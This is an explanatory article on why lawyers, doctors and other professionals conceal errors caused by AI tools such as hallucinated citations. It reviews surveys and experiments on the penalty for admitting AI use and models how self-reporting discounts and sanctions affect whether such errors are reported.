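# Why professionals hide errors made by AI tools, and which sanctions bring them to light

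## What is an AI-caused error, and what can be hidden about it?

Lawyers, doctors, consultants and researchers use generative AI tools to draft text, summarize documents and find sources. An AI-caused error is a mistake in professional work that came from the output of an AI tool and that a person passed on, whether or not checking would have caught it. That person is often the first to notice the error. Whether anyone else learns of it then depends largely on what the person decides to say, and that decision depends on how employers, clients, courts and colleagues treat people who admit mistakes.

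Suppose an associate at a professional firm writes a memo with the help of an AI tool and sends it to a client. The next morning, the associate looks up the source for the memo's main conclusion and finds that it does not exist. The source is a hallucination, which is content that an AI model invents and presents as fact. Nobody else knows. The client has raised no questions, and the supervising partner approved the memo without checking the source.

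### Kinds of concealment

The associate may have hidden the use of AI before any error came to light. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 knowledge workers in the winter of 2024–25 and found that many of them removed the traces of AI from their work. Some did so because they feared that colleagues would think less of them. Others were mainly improving weak text, and took the disappearance of the traces as proof of their expertise. One had fixed a colleague's spreadsheet formula with an AI tool and didn't mention the tool ("She thought I was a genius"). When workers hide their use of AI, their colleagues cannot learn from it, and their employer underestimates how much work is done with AI. If a mistake surfaces later, nobody has a reason to suspect the tool.

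Hiding the error itself is simpler. The associate says nothing, the client keeps relying on the memo, and the firm's records show no error.

The associate can also admit the error but leave out the AI's part in it, for instance by telling the partner that a citation got garbled in the notes. The client still gets a correction, which is what the client most needs, but the firm puts the error down to a careless employee and does not look at the tool. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the chief judge of a US federal appeals court describes a lawyer who gave this kind of account (Elrod, 2026). The lawyer blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" for false quotations and did not mention AI in her first answer.

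Correcting the error quietly is perhaps the most tempting option. The associate replaces the invented source with a genuine one and sends the client an "updated version" without saying why. The file is now right, but nothing prompts a client who acted on the memo last night to reconsider, and the firm has no record that the tool failed. The client is also not told if the genuine source supports the conclusion less well than the invented one did.

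A person can also blame AI for their own mistake. An associate who misread a real source might say that the tool summarized it wrongly, hoping that a software fault will look more forgivable than carelessness. Others then look for a defect the tool may not have, while the actual cause, such as haste or poor supervision, goes uncorrected. One reason to save the prompt and output is that they would usually show whether the tool made the error.

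To see how each kind of behavior distorts the data, suppose a firm produces 1,000 memos with an AI tool in a year and 20 of them contain an invented source. The true error rate is 2%.

| What staff do | What the firm sees |
|---|---|
| Hide 15 of the 20 errors | 5 AI-caused errors, a rate of 0.5% |
| Admit all 20, but hide the AI's part in 15 | A rate of 0.5%, and 15 extra "human" errors |
| Quietly correct 15 | A rate of 0.5%, though 15 clients hold a corrected memo |
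| Hide AI use in half the memos | 10 errors in 500 known AI memos: the right rate, but half the failures |
| Blame AI for 10 mistakes of their own | 30 errors, a rate of 3% |

The fourth row applies if errors are spread evenly across the memos and the firm attributes the other ten to people. If the firm recognized all 20 errors as the tool's but still knew of only 500 AI-assisted memos, it would calculate an error rate of 4%, twice the true rate. Hidden use can therefore conceal a tool's errors or make the tool look worse than it is.

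Outside researchers can repair only some of this damage. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers without relying on authors' admissions. It counted the references that matched no known publication, took the rate from before language models spread as the normal level of bibliographic error, and treated the excess as hallucinated. It estimates that four large collections of papers contained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. This method gives a total but cannot establish which of the unmatched references came from a model, or which model and prompt produced them. Often only the people who wrote the papers could supply that information.

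### Who could be told

Reporting an error means telling one's own organization, a regulator or an incident database about it. Disclosing an error means telling whoever it affects, such as a patient, a client or a court. For example, an associate at a law firm reports an error by telling a partner and discloses it by telling the client. The associate can do one without the other, and the firm may well prefer that the partner hears first.

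A self-report is a report by the person who made or passed on the error, before anyone else has found it. The associate can still make one this morning. If the client asks for a copy of the source in the afternoon, it will be too late to self-report, because the associate will be answering the client's question.

If the associate had checked the source before sending the memo, the invention would have been a near miss, meaning an error that was caught or that by luck did no harm. A near miss exposes the same fault in the tool with almost no damage. It is also very easy to forget about, because no injured person is owed an explanation.

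The possible recipients can do quite different things with the news.

| Recipient | What the recipient could do | What the recipient needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Correct the memo, search other work for the same fault, change how staff check AI output | The error, and that it came from the tool |
| Client or patient | Stop relying on the work, reverse a decision, seek further advice or compensation | The error and what depends on it |
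| Court or regulator | Correct its own record, warn the profession, write rules, impose penalties | The error, who signed the work and how they checked it |
| Public incident database | Connect similar failures at different employers and let others search them | The type of failure, the tool and the setting |
| Developer (the company that builds the AI system) | Reproduce the fault and reduce it for every user | The prompt, the output and the version of the model |

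An admission that leaves out the AI can still protect a client from harm, but it gives the database and the developer nothing they can use to prevent the next error. A supervisor who receives it can still correct the memo, but has no reason to check other memos for AI errors.

Professionals tend to owe duties to the people they deal with directly. In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that if the lawyer had discovered the inaccuracies after filing her brief, she should have alerted the court immediately and asked for permission to file a correct one. The lawyer owes that duty to the court, not to the company whose software produced the text.

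The consequences the associate can expect for telling any of these people depend on the sanction regime, which is the set of formal and informal rules that determine what happens to someone who makes, reports or hides an error. The formal rules include the firm's written policy, the profession's code of conduct and the law. The informal rules may include the partner's habit of giving the interesting work to associates who never bring bad news.

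### How a model comes to invent a source

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. It picks up patterns that repeat, such as spelling, grammar and the layout of a citation. It can't work out one-off facts, such as the page numbers of an obscure article, because they follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove for a simplified setting that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthdays. Later training reduces such errors, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. When a user asks for a source the model hasn't learned, it can fill in the usual citation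 format with plausible but invented details.

### Why these errors differ from ordinary slips

A fault in an AI tool can recur for everyone who uses it, whereas an associate who miscopies a page number affects one memo. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) gives an example from academic publishing. As a journal editor, Williamson received a manuscript that cited "Education governance and datafication", a paper listed under Williamson's name that Williamson had never written. A search then turned up another fictitious reference with the same title, a second author and a different journal. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, an editors' summary of a paper on this case, describes such references as predictable recombinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. AI may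 not be the only cause, because people also copy references from one another and, as Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, ghost references existed before language models.

Programmers routinely install packages of ready-made code by name, and AI coding tools sometimes suggest names that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) gave each of a group of 2026 models 39,969 prompts. Even the model with the lowest rate of such errors mentioned nonexistent packages 1,098 times, using only 605 different names, so some names came up repeatedly. An attacker can register one of these names, attach malicious code to it and wait for a programmer to follow the suggestion. The study found that at least one invented name had been used this way. A single report of an invented name could therefore protect other programmers who are about to receive the same suggestion.

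Invented references repeat less consistently. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models, several of them small and cheap, for scholarly references and repeated each request three times. References that a model gave only once in three attempts matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice. The fakes mostly change from one attempt to the next, but the tendency to fabricate persists. All ten models showed it, and it was stronger in some fields than others. In structural engineering, 50.1% of references did not match a real publication, compared with 26.6% in AI and language processing. Two engineers at different firms may thus run into the same weakness but see different nonexistent papers, and their reports will look unrelated until somebody compares them.

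A second run of the tool may also fail to expose the first run's mistake. In a forecasting experiment, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they tended to be wrong on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found strongly correlated errors even among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For citations, Naser's results suggest that agreement between models is a fairly good sign, but agreement would be much weaker evidence for a judgment or an estimate in the associate's memo.

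AI output also reads as finished work. An invented source has none of the gaps, margin queries or half-complete references that often show where a human author was unsure. *GhostCite* (2026) notes that citations follow rigid templates, which a model easily imitates. Many fake citations also contain genuine parts. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI works on the problem, calls these "Frankenstein" citations in a *Nature* feature excerpted by Longreads (2026). Fake citations usually appear among sound ones. Zhao and colleagues found them spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few, and 85.3% of those in a set of biology preprints remained in the published journal version.

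Yet a nonexistent source is among the easier AI errors to catch. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) notes that a reference either leads to a real work by compatible authors or does not, but it often takes an expert to judge whether a technical statement has support. If the tool had instead attached a false claim to a real source, the associate's search this morning would have found the source, and the associate might not have checked further. That kind of error is easier to hide because others are less able to discover it.

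The person who signs the work remains responsible for it. The court in *Fletcher* considered a special rule requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided against it because existing rules already require lawyers to verify what they file. So "the tool invented it" explains an associate's error but doesn't excuse it. An associate who reports the tool's failure also admits to not checking the source, and that admission is attached to the associate's name whether or not the developer ever hears of it.

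## How often do workers hide AI use and AI errors, and what does admitting them cost?

Universities and software companies have asked tens of thousands of workers whether they hide their use of AI, but they have asked much less about hidden errors. Most estimates of how many people would stay quiet in the associate's position are therefore based on answers about hidden use. Experiments offer better evidence on the consequences of speaking up. Most of them measure the AI-use penalty, the loss of trust or standing that a person suffers when others learn that AI did part of the work.

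### Surveys of hidden use

The largest survey comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which helped pay for it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people, about 32,000 of them employed, in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They asked employees who used AI how often they had "avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and how often they had "presented AI-generated content as your own". When the answers to both questions were combined, 57% admitted to hiding AI's role in their work.

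That figure includes everyone who gave an answer other than "never", so a worker who once failed to mention that AI had tidied up an email counts the same as one who presents AI-written reports as their own every week. In the same survey, workers were most likely to have put sensitive company information into public AI tools where the employer had banned generative AI (67%), and least likely where it had no policy (33%). Bans may lead workers to hide their AI use, or employers with a leak problem may be more likely to impose bans, but a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

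WalkMe, an SAP-owned company that sells software to help staff use digital tools, has polled American workers who use AI on the job. According to its report *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026), the share who had passed off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. The polling firm Propeller Insights questioned 1,000 workers in July 2025 and 2,037 in June 2026. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points between samples of that size, so it is unlikely to explain the 16-point fall.

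It is less clear what the falling figure measures. WalkMe (2025) reported that 49% of workers had claimed not to use AI, to avoid judgment. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘AI shame’ is running rampant in the corporate sector*, reported that 48.8% hid their use for the same reason. Denying AI use, hiding it and passing off its output as one's own are different acts, and it would be quite a coincidence if almost exactly the same share of workers admitted to each. WalkMe may have asked one question and paraphrased it in three ways. Its press releases omit the exact wording, and if that wording changed between the two years, that could explain some of the fall.

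Two other companies worded their questions differently again. Mealha's *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* describes a survey commissioned by Use.AI, which sells access to several language models through one subscription. The résumé company Novoresume published its own results in *The AI Workplace Audit*.

| Survey | Respondents | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
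| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, 47 countries | Avoiding mention of AI use, or presenting AI content as their own, at least "rarely" | 57% |
| WalkMe, 2025 | 1,000 US workers who use AI | Claiming not to use AI, to avoid judgment | 49% |
| Mealha, on Use.AI | 9,684 working adults in Europe and the Americas | Submitting AI-assisted work without mentioning it | 39% |
| WalkMe, 2026 | 2,037 US workers who use AI | Passing off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |
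| Novoresume | AI users in a sample of 1,000 workers | Having a manager with no idea how much they use AI | 21.6% |
| Novoresume | The same | Actively hiding their use of AI | 1% |

The samples differ, but question wording probably explains much of the gap between 57% and 1%. Few people say they are actively hiding something nobody has asked about. As Mealha notes, most workplaces don't require staff to disclose AI use, so a worker who says nothing usually breaks no rule.

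*The Fabricated Front* (2026) draws on transcripts in which workers discussed their use of AI with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The workers seldom saw AI as a problem when it changed how they produced a document but left the document much the same. Employers tend to treat the finished email or closed ticket as proof of work, so these workers could call the change efficiency. They were more careful when a piece was supposed to sound like them, or when they might have to defend it as their own. People may be franker with a chatbot than with a colleague, or they may give it a more flattering account.

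Xia and colleagues' 19 interviewees edited the traces of AI out of their work. Fear of breaking a ban can't explain this, because the researchers had excluded people whose employers prohibited generative AI. The paper also cites research on the word "delve", which became less common once people learned that readers took it as a sign of AI.

Most of the sponsors have something to sell. WalkMe concludes that workers need more guidance inside the tools they use, which is what it sells. KPMG advises companies on AI, though the university team ran the study independently. Sponsors that sell a solution have some reason to prefer questions that make the problem look big. But respondents' embarrassment can make the figures too low. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this may have happened in their survey, even though it was anonymous, and Ling and colleagues (2025) found that people under-reported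 their use of AI even in a university survey where little was at stake.

### Surveys of errors

Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees how often they had made mistakes in their work due to AI. Some 56% said they had, including 25% who chose "rarely". The researchers did not ask whether respondents had told anyone.

The figures for hidden AI use and AI mistakes only loosely constrain how many employees have hidden a mistake. If 57% of employees have hidden their use of AI and 56% have made a mistake because of it, between 13% and 56% have done both at some point. Even an employee who has done both may have admitted the mistake.

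Managers can report only the errors they notice. In January 2026 the careers site Resume.org polled 1,146 American managers, and HCAMag's *Workers' AI errors proving costly to employers* reports that 70% had seen at least one AI-related error by someone they managed in the past year, including 43% who had seen this "several times" and 12% "many times". A manager usually has several staff, so the 70% is not the share of workers who made errors.

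A survey for Writer, a company that sells an AI platform to large businesses, comes closest to asking about silence. The research firm Workplace Intelligence carried it out between December 17, 2025 and January 25, 2026, according to its *Case Study*. The sample consisted of 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Australia, as Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) sets out. The employees all used AI and had non-technical jobs. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, which wrongly presents the sample as British, gives the relevant results:

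- 28% of employees had seen AI tools at work produce output that was dangerously wrong, unethical or biased.
- 30% did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behavior inside the company, because they feared retaliation.
- 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

Executives do seem too optimistic, but the last two figures can both be true. An executive who thinks staff are generally comfortable may be right about most of them and wrong about the 30%. The question also concerned the behavior of AI tools. An employee can report a tool's biased answers without confessing to anything, but the associate would have to admit to sending a client an invented source, and more than 30% of employees might feel unsafe doing that.

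Writer's results also suggest that workers may stay silent to protect their careers, apart from any shame about using AI. In *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 77% of executives warned that employees who refuse to become proficient with AI would not be considered for promotion, and 60% planned to lay off those who can't or won't adopt it. HRreview adds that staff may keep quiet about AI's failures to avoid looking resistant to innovation. In such a company, an employee can lose standing by appearing to use AI too much or by appearing not to believe in it.

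The share of AI-caused errors that people knowingly conceal is unknown. None of these surveys covered whether workers had found an AI error in work they had already passed on and whether they had then told anyone. Counts of uncorrected errors, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues, do not show this either, because they do not distinguish authors who never noticed an invented reference from authors who noticed it and kept quiet.

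### The penalty for admitting AI use

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. Participants judged professors, analysts, designers, managers and others who either disclosed that they had used AI or did not, and they had less trust in those who disclosed it. In one experiment, students trusted a professor about 16% less if the professor disclosed using AI to help with grading than if the professor disclosed nothing. Softer wording did not remove the effect, which appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to legitimacy, because people have expectations about how a professional does a job and many still saw AI use as falling outside them.

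In their last experiment, participants lost more trust in a person whose AI use a third party revealed than in one who disclosed it. A worker therefore keeps the most trust by staying quiet and never being found out, and the least by staying quiet and being exposed. Disclosure falls in between, so whether it is the better choice depends on how likely exposure is.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants in total. In the first, participants imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary tool for building dashboards at work. Those in the AI group expected colleagues to find them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell a manager what they had used. In the second, participants did rate employees who got help from AI as lazier and less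 competent than employees who got help elsewhere or had none. In the later experiments, managers who rarely used AI were less inclined to hire a candidate who used it regularly, but managers who used it often were not. These experiments also found a smaller penalty when AI was clearly useful for the task.

Specialists judge one another similarly. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which physicians read descriptions of other physicians and rated those who relied on generative AI as having weaker clinical skills.

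The software company Atlassian also found a penalty for disclosing AI use. In its experiment, 961 American knowledge workers evaluated identical work by a colleague who either had or had not disclosed using AI. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague who had disclosed it for a high-visibility project. Atlassian says that they rated AI users "10 times lazier", but that multiple is harder to interpret because it could come from a very low starting point.

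### What people do when others can see their reliance on AI

In most of these experiments, participants gave opinions about people they would never meet. Almog ran a field experiment in which workers had money at stake, hiring 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork in July 2025 for a job that paid $10. Each worker sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven". After each choice, an AI model recommended a category, and if the two differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time, which was a higher accuracy than any of them achieved alone.

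A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and the scores influenced who would get a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew the specialist had been told to look for whoever would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task, so they had no official reason to avoid the AI.

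Workers still relied less on the AI when their reliance was visible. They switched to its answer on 26.2% of pictures, compared with 30.5% when their reliance was private. On pictures where the AI disagreed with them, the rate fell from 64% to 56%. Their final accuracy dropped from 79.1% to 76.4%. They had not become more discerning about which advice to take, since rejecting some of the AI's recommendations at random would have lowered their accuracy about as much.

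Almog models a worker deciding whether to switch from their first answer to the AI's. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in the first answer and *κ* the AI's accuracy, which here is 0.85. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever *p* is below *κ*. If the evaluator also marks workers down for relying on AI, and *λ* is the size of that penalty relative to the reward for accuracy, the worker should switch only when *p* is below *κ* − *λ*. A worker whose confidence falls between those two thresholds knowingly keeps the answer that is more likely to be wrong.

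Almog estimated the penalty from scores that some of the workers later gave one another's records. They added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on AI, so accepting three more AI recommendations lowered a score slightly more than getting one more picture wrong. If workers expected that penalty, *λ* would be about 0.36 and the threshold would drop to roughly 0.49. Someone who was only 50% sure of an answer would then reject advice that was right 85% of the time. The workers' behavior actually changed much less than this, so most of them either expected a milder penalty or cared about accuracy for its own sake.

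Some of the penalty may reflect a fair inference, since a worker who reaches a given score with less help might be more skilled. But when Almog told some workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform, they avoided the AI just as much as the others. They seemed to worry about looking unsure of their own judgment. When workers could choose one strength for their public feedback to emphasize, 11.9% of those whose reliance on the AI was private chose confidence in their judgment, compared with 25.8% of those who expected the feedback to mention their AI use as well.

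Almog's university was concerned that publishing workers' reliance on AI could harm them, so Almog asked workers in the experiment's visible groups whether to leave that information out of their feedback. About 30% asked to have it removed, which is close to a direct measure of the wish to conceal.

The freelancers couldn't hide their reliance on AI from the specialist, so they reduced it. Office workers can instead use tools that their employer can't see. In WalkMe's 2025 survey, 78% of workers already used AI tools that their employer had not provided. If an employer starts logging AI use to trace errors, some staff might therefore use AI less and make more mistakes of their own, while others might switch to tools that the employer can't see.

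### The cost when the work is wrong

All of these experiments concern people who used AI, but the associate has to admit both to using AI and to passing on a mistake. There is less evidence on that combination, and the best of it comes from an experiment on legal blame.

For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. In some versions, the radiologist had worked without AI. In others, an AI system had also missed the abnormality, or had flagged it but the radiologist had disagreed. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

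| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had correctly disagreed. When the AI had made the same mistake, they were at most slightly more lenient than when no AI was involved, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Unlike the evaluators in the workplace experiments, these jurors did not appear to penalize the use of AI as such. Telling them how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist.

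A shared miss is the closer match for an AI-caused error, because the professional passes on the tool's mistake. On this evidence, telling a jury about the tool in that situation neither excuses the doctor nor makes the doctor's position much worse. But a radiologist who overruled a correct warning has strong reason to hope that nobody kept the AI's output. The participants read short descriptions alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other.

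Much of the anger at work is about who has to check AI output. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, complained that colleagues had skipped review and left them to do the checking. Some disliked getting polished drafts with no warning that the details were unchecked. Another respondent hated the warnings too, because a note asking the recipient to verify AI-generated content felt like "subcontracting the work to ME!" That person said such behavior was hard to recover from: "I'll be on guard for any future work from that person." The associate would be admitting to skipping review, so the experiments on AI use alone probably understate the penalty.

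### Blaming the AI

*Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) study in which some professionals put too much of the blame for errors on AI, rather than playing down its part. BCG's researchers gave more than 1,200 human resources and finance workers the same document, which contained several mistakes. They told one group that a human employee had written it, another that an AI tool had, and a third that it was the work of a named AI "employee".

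The third group found fewer of the mistakes, felt less accountable, blamed the AI more readily for an error and was more likely to ask a colleague to review the document. The setting is fairly common, since nearly a third of the managers in the study presented AI to their staff as a teammate or employee, and more than a fifth listed AI agents on their organization charts.

The study shows that changing a label can move blame from a person to a tool. It does not show that people will blame AI for their own errors, because the participants were reviewing someone else's document. Some staff may hide AI's role in errors while others use AI as an excuse, and these distortions do not cancel out. Even if the total number of errors attributed to AI happened to be right, the firm would investigate some faults the tool doesn't have and miss some real ones.

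Presenting an AI tool as a named employee might make errors easier to report, because the person reporting them can blame the AI. But the reports would be less accurate, and presenting AI this way also led people to catch fewer errors.

### Is the penalty shrinking?

The main evidence that fewer workers are hiding their AI use is the fall in WalkMe's figures. WalkMe attributes the fall to workers "becoming more comfortable". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, is more skeptical about the same survey and argues that workers stopped lying because they no longer needed to, now that 90% of them feel confident with AI. Either way, fewer people seem to think they have something to hide. The respondents may also have changed. Each poll covered only workers who used AI, and as the technology spreads, that group includes more people whose colleagues all use it too.

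The experiments give some reason to expect the penalty for admitting AI use to shrink. Reif, Larrick and Soll found that managers who often used AI were more accepting of candidates who did the same, and there are more such managers every year. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller loss of trust among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, although some loss remained. In some companies, heavy use has become an advantage. Writer reports that the most active AI users were three times as likely as slow adopters to have received both a promotion and a raise in the past year. However, Writer sells AI, and ambitious employees may simply have adopted it sooner.

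By contrast, Atlassian found a large penalty and concluded that the stigma remains severe even as people become less secretive about using AI. The experiments used different tasks, participants and measures, so comparing older and newer results can't establish a trend. Repeating one of the experiments with the same design would be far more informative than another survey.

The penalty for using AI will probably continue to fall where managers use it themselves, and more slowly where clients pay for a professional's own judgment. Admitting an AI-caused error may not become much easier, because where everyone uses these tools, everyone knows that their output needs checking, and a person who did not check has less of an excuse. The complaints in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* date from September 2026, when AI was already routine at work, and they were mostly about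 colleagues who had forwarded AI output without reading it.

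## When does it pay a professional to keep quiet?

The associate who found the invented source must decide whether to tell the partner. Comparing what the associate could lose either way shows why a fairly honest person might say nothing, and which changes to the sanctions would alter the decision.

If the associate says nothing, someone may still find the error and trace it to the associate. The chance of this is the detection probability, *p*. If this happens, the associate suffers a total loss *S*, which covers any formal penalty, the damage to trust and the extra anger at the concealment. The expected loss from silence is *pS*.

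The costs of reporting are certain. They consist of the sanction after a self-report (*s*), the reputational cost (*r*), which includes the AI-use penalty, and the effort of explaining and correcting the memo (*c*). A person who weighs only these costs reports when

*s* + *r* + *c* < *pS*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.2, *S* is 10, *s* is 3, *r* is 2 and *c* is 0.5. The associate would lose 5.5 by reporting the error and an average of 2 by staying silent, so the error stays hidden, although the loss if caught would be nearly twice the loss from reporting. The associate would report only if the chance of being caught were above 55%.

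| Change to the sanction regime | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 2 | Silence |
| Double both *s* and *S* | 8.5 | 4 | Silence |
| Triple *S* only | 5.5 | 6 | Report |
| Cut *s* to zero | 2.5 | 2 | Silence |
| Cut *s* to zero and *r* to 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Report |

A firm that doubles all its penalties for AI errors widens the gap between the cost of reporting and the expected cost of silence from 3.5 to 4.5. Scaling *s* and *S* equally cannot make reporting less costly than silence while *s*/*S* (here 0.3) is greater than *p* (0.2), because the cost of reporting then rises faster than the expected cost of silence. An amnesty also fails in this example, because the associate's embarrassment and effort alone exceed the expected cost of silence.

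The associate can also correct the memo quietly. Suppose this takes the same effort of 0.5 and halves the chance of being caught. At the original penalties, the expected loss is then 1.5, less than for either reporting or silence. Tripling *S* makes reporting better than silence, but a quiet correction is better still, with an expected loss of 3.5 against 5.5 for reporting. The heavier penalty therefore leads the associate to correct the memo but not to report the error. In the last row of the table, reporting has an expected loss of 1 and is better than a quiet correction too.

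### Charging less for a self-report

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyzes an authority that catches only some of the people who cause harm. If the authority charges people who report themselves slightly less than the expected sanction for silence, they will report. Deterrence hardly changes, because the expected sanction for causing harm is almost the same as before. With the associate's numbers, the authority would charge 1.9 for a self-report instead of a one-in-five chance of 10. It no longer has to search for the people who come forward, and they trade the risk of a large sanction for a smaller, certain one.

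That calculation treats the sanction as the only loss from reporting, but the associate also bears *r* and *c*, which total 2.5, so the firm would have to pay the associate slightly more than 0.5 for a report. If the firm could reduce *r* to 0.5, it could impose a sanction of 0.9 and still receive the report, because the associate's total loss would be 1.9. Cutting *s* to zero as well, as in the last row of the table, halves the loss from making an error and may lead associates to check less. An amnesty therefore won't produce reports if partners hold grudges, but a firm whose partners treat self-reporters decently can keep a modest formal penalty and still get them.

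Friehe (2006), in *Fairness and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, departs from earlier models by assuming that offenders privately learn how likely they are to be caught, for example by noticing a witness. Only those whose risk is above a certain level then report. If reporting costs the associate 1 and *S* is 10, an associate who puts the risk below 10% stays silent. A discount therefore mainly prompts reports of errors that were likely to surface anyway, and the subtle ones remain hidden. Friehe still finds that some discount reduces total costs to society, because fewer guilty people escape.

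Friehe summarizes three papers by Innes that add other advantages. Self-reporters repair harm, a discount avoids punishing easily caught offenders too heavily, and people spend less on avoiding detection. For the associate's client, prompt repair may matter more than the firm's savings on investigations.

The threat to catch those who stay silent must also be credible. Gerlach (2013), in *Self-Reporting, Investigation, and Evidentiary Standards*, considers an authority that cannot commit in advance to investigating. Stronger incentives to report then go with less investigation, perhaps because there is less left to find once most offenders have come forward. A firm, for example, might stop checking memos because its reporting scheme seems to work. In Gerlach's model, all violators report only if the authority offers full amnesty, and self-reporting schemes are inefficient when the harm is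 great.

### How AI shifts the costs

*p* is probably rising for nonexistent sources, because anyone who has an old document can run an automated check like the one by Zhao and colleagues, even years later. Outsiders are less able to check a confidential memo, but the client still can. *p* may be very low when AI has misread a genuine source, and asking another model to review the memo may not help much, since models often make the same errors.

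Some uses of AI are also easier to spot than others. *The Fabricated Front* notes that AI-written prose leaves clues, such as many dashes, which one early-years educator deleted from observations of children. Other work leaves no such clues. One worker let AI do all the work on a database design, and colleagues now come to that worker for expertise. But hiding the AI mainly keeps attention off the tool. It does less to protect the associate, whose name is on the memo, so anyone who finds the error knows whom to ask.

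AI may increase *S* because discovery reveals that the associate used AI, did not check its output and then kept quiet. The use of AI is little reason to lower *s*, since whoever signs the work is responsible for it. The effort *c* depends on who receives the report. The associate can tell the partner in a minute, but a report that the developer can use takes longer, and an associate who did not save the prompt may be unable to reproduce the fault.

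Disclosure may harm a professional's reputation more when the work is important. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that scholars have little to lose by disclosing AI use in a minor paper but much to lose in one that could make their career, because the disclosure stays attached to the paper. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the effect. If the argument also applies to professional firms, they will hear least about AI errors in their most important cases.

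Working in a team should reduce *r*. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) points out that an economist who discloses AI use in a solo paper identifies the person who ran the model, while a coauthored paper can say that the team used AI without naming anyone. In the raw data, however, solo authors disclosed more often than teams of any size, the opposite of what we would expect if this were the main influence. The comparison is not a clean test, because a paper without a disclosure may have involved no AI, but it gives reason to doubt that *r* is the whole explanation. Solo authors may disclose more often because they have nobody to consult before adding the sentence.

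### Who gains from a report

The associate's comparison leaves out the tool's other users. Suppose a usable report would prevent errors that would otherwise cause them losses of 20 in total (another illustrative number). The associate gets none of that 20, so reporting still means giving up 5.5 to avoid an expected loss of 2.

The associate receives far less of a report's value than society does, and the report also costs the associate more. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) explains that a fine is a cost to the firm that pays it but only a transfer for society as a whole. Some of the associate's lost reputation is also a transfer if a colleague gets the next good assignment instead. The cost to society is then mainly the effort of 0.5 and whatever part of the lost reputation benefits nobody.

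The value of a report to others depends on how widely the fault recurs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of three models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. These studies suggest that a report about one tool can sometimes warn people who use another, though neither examined memos or citations.

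The first report of a fault is much more useful than the fiftieth, but an associate who finds a fault can't tell whether others have reported it. Everyone who has seen it can hope that someone else has already told the developer, and if they all keep quiet for that reason, the developer never hears about it.

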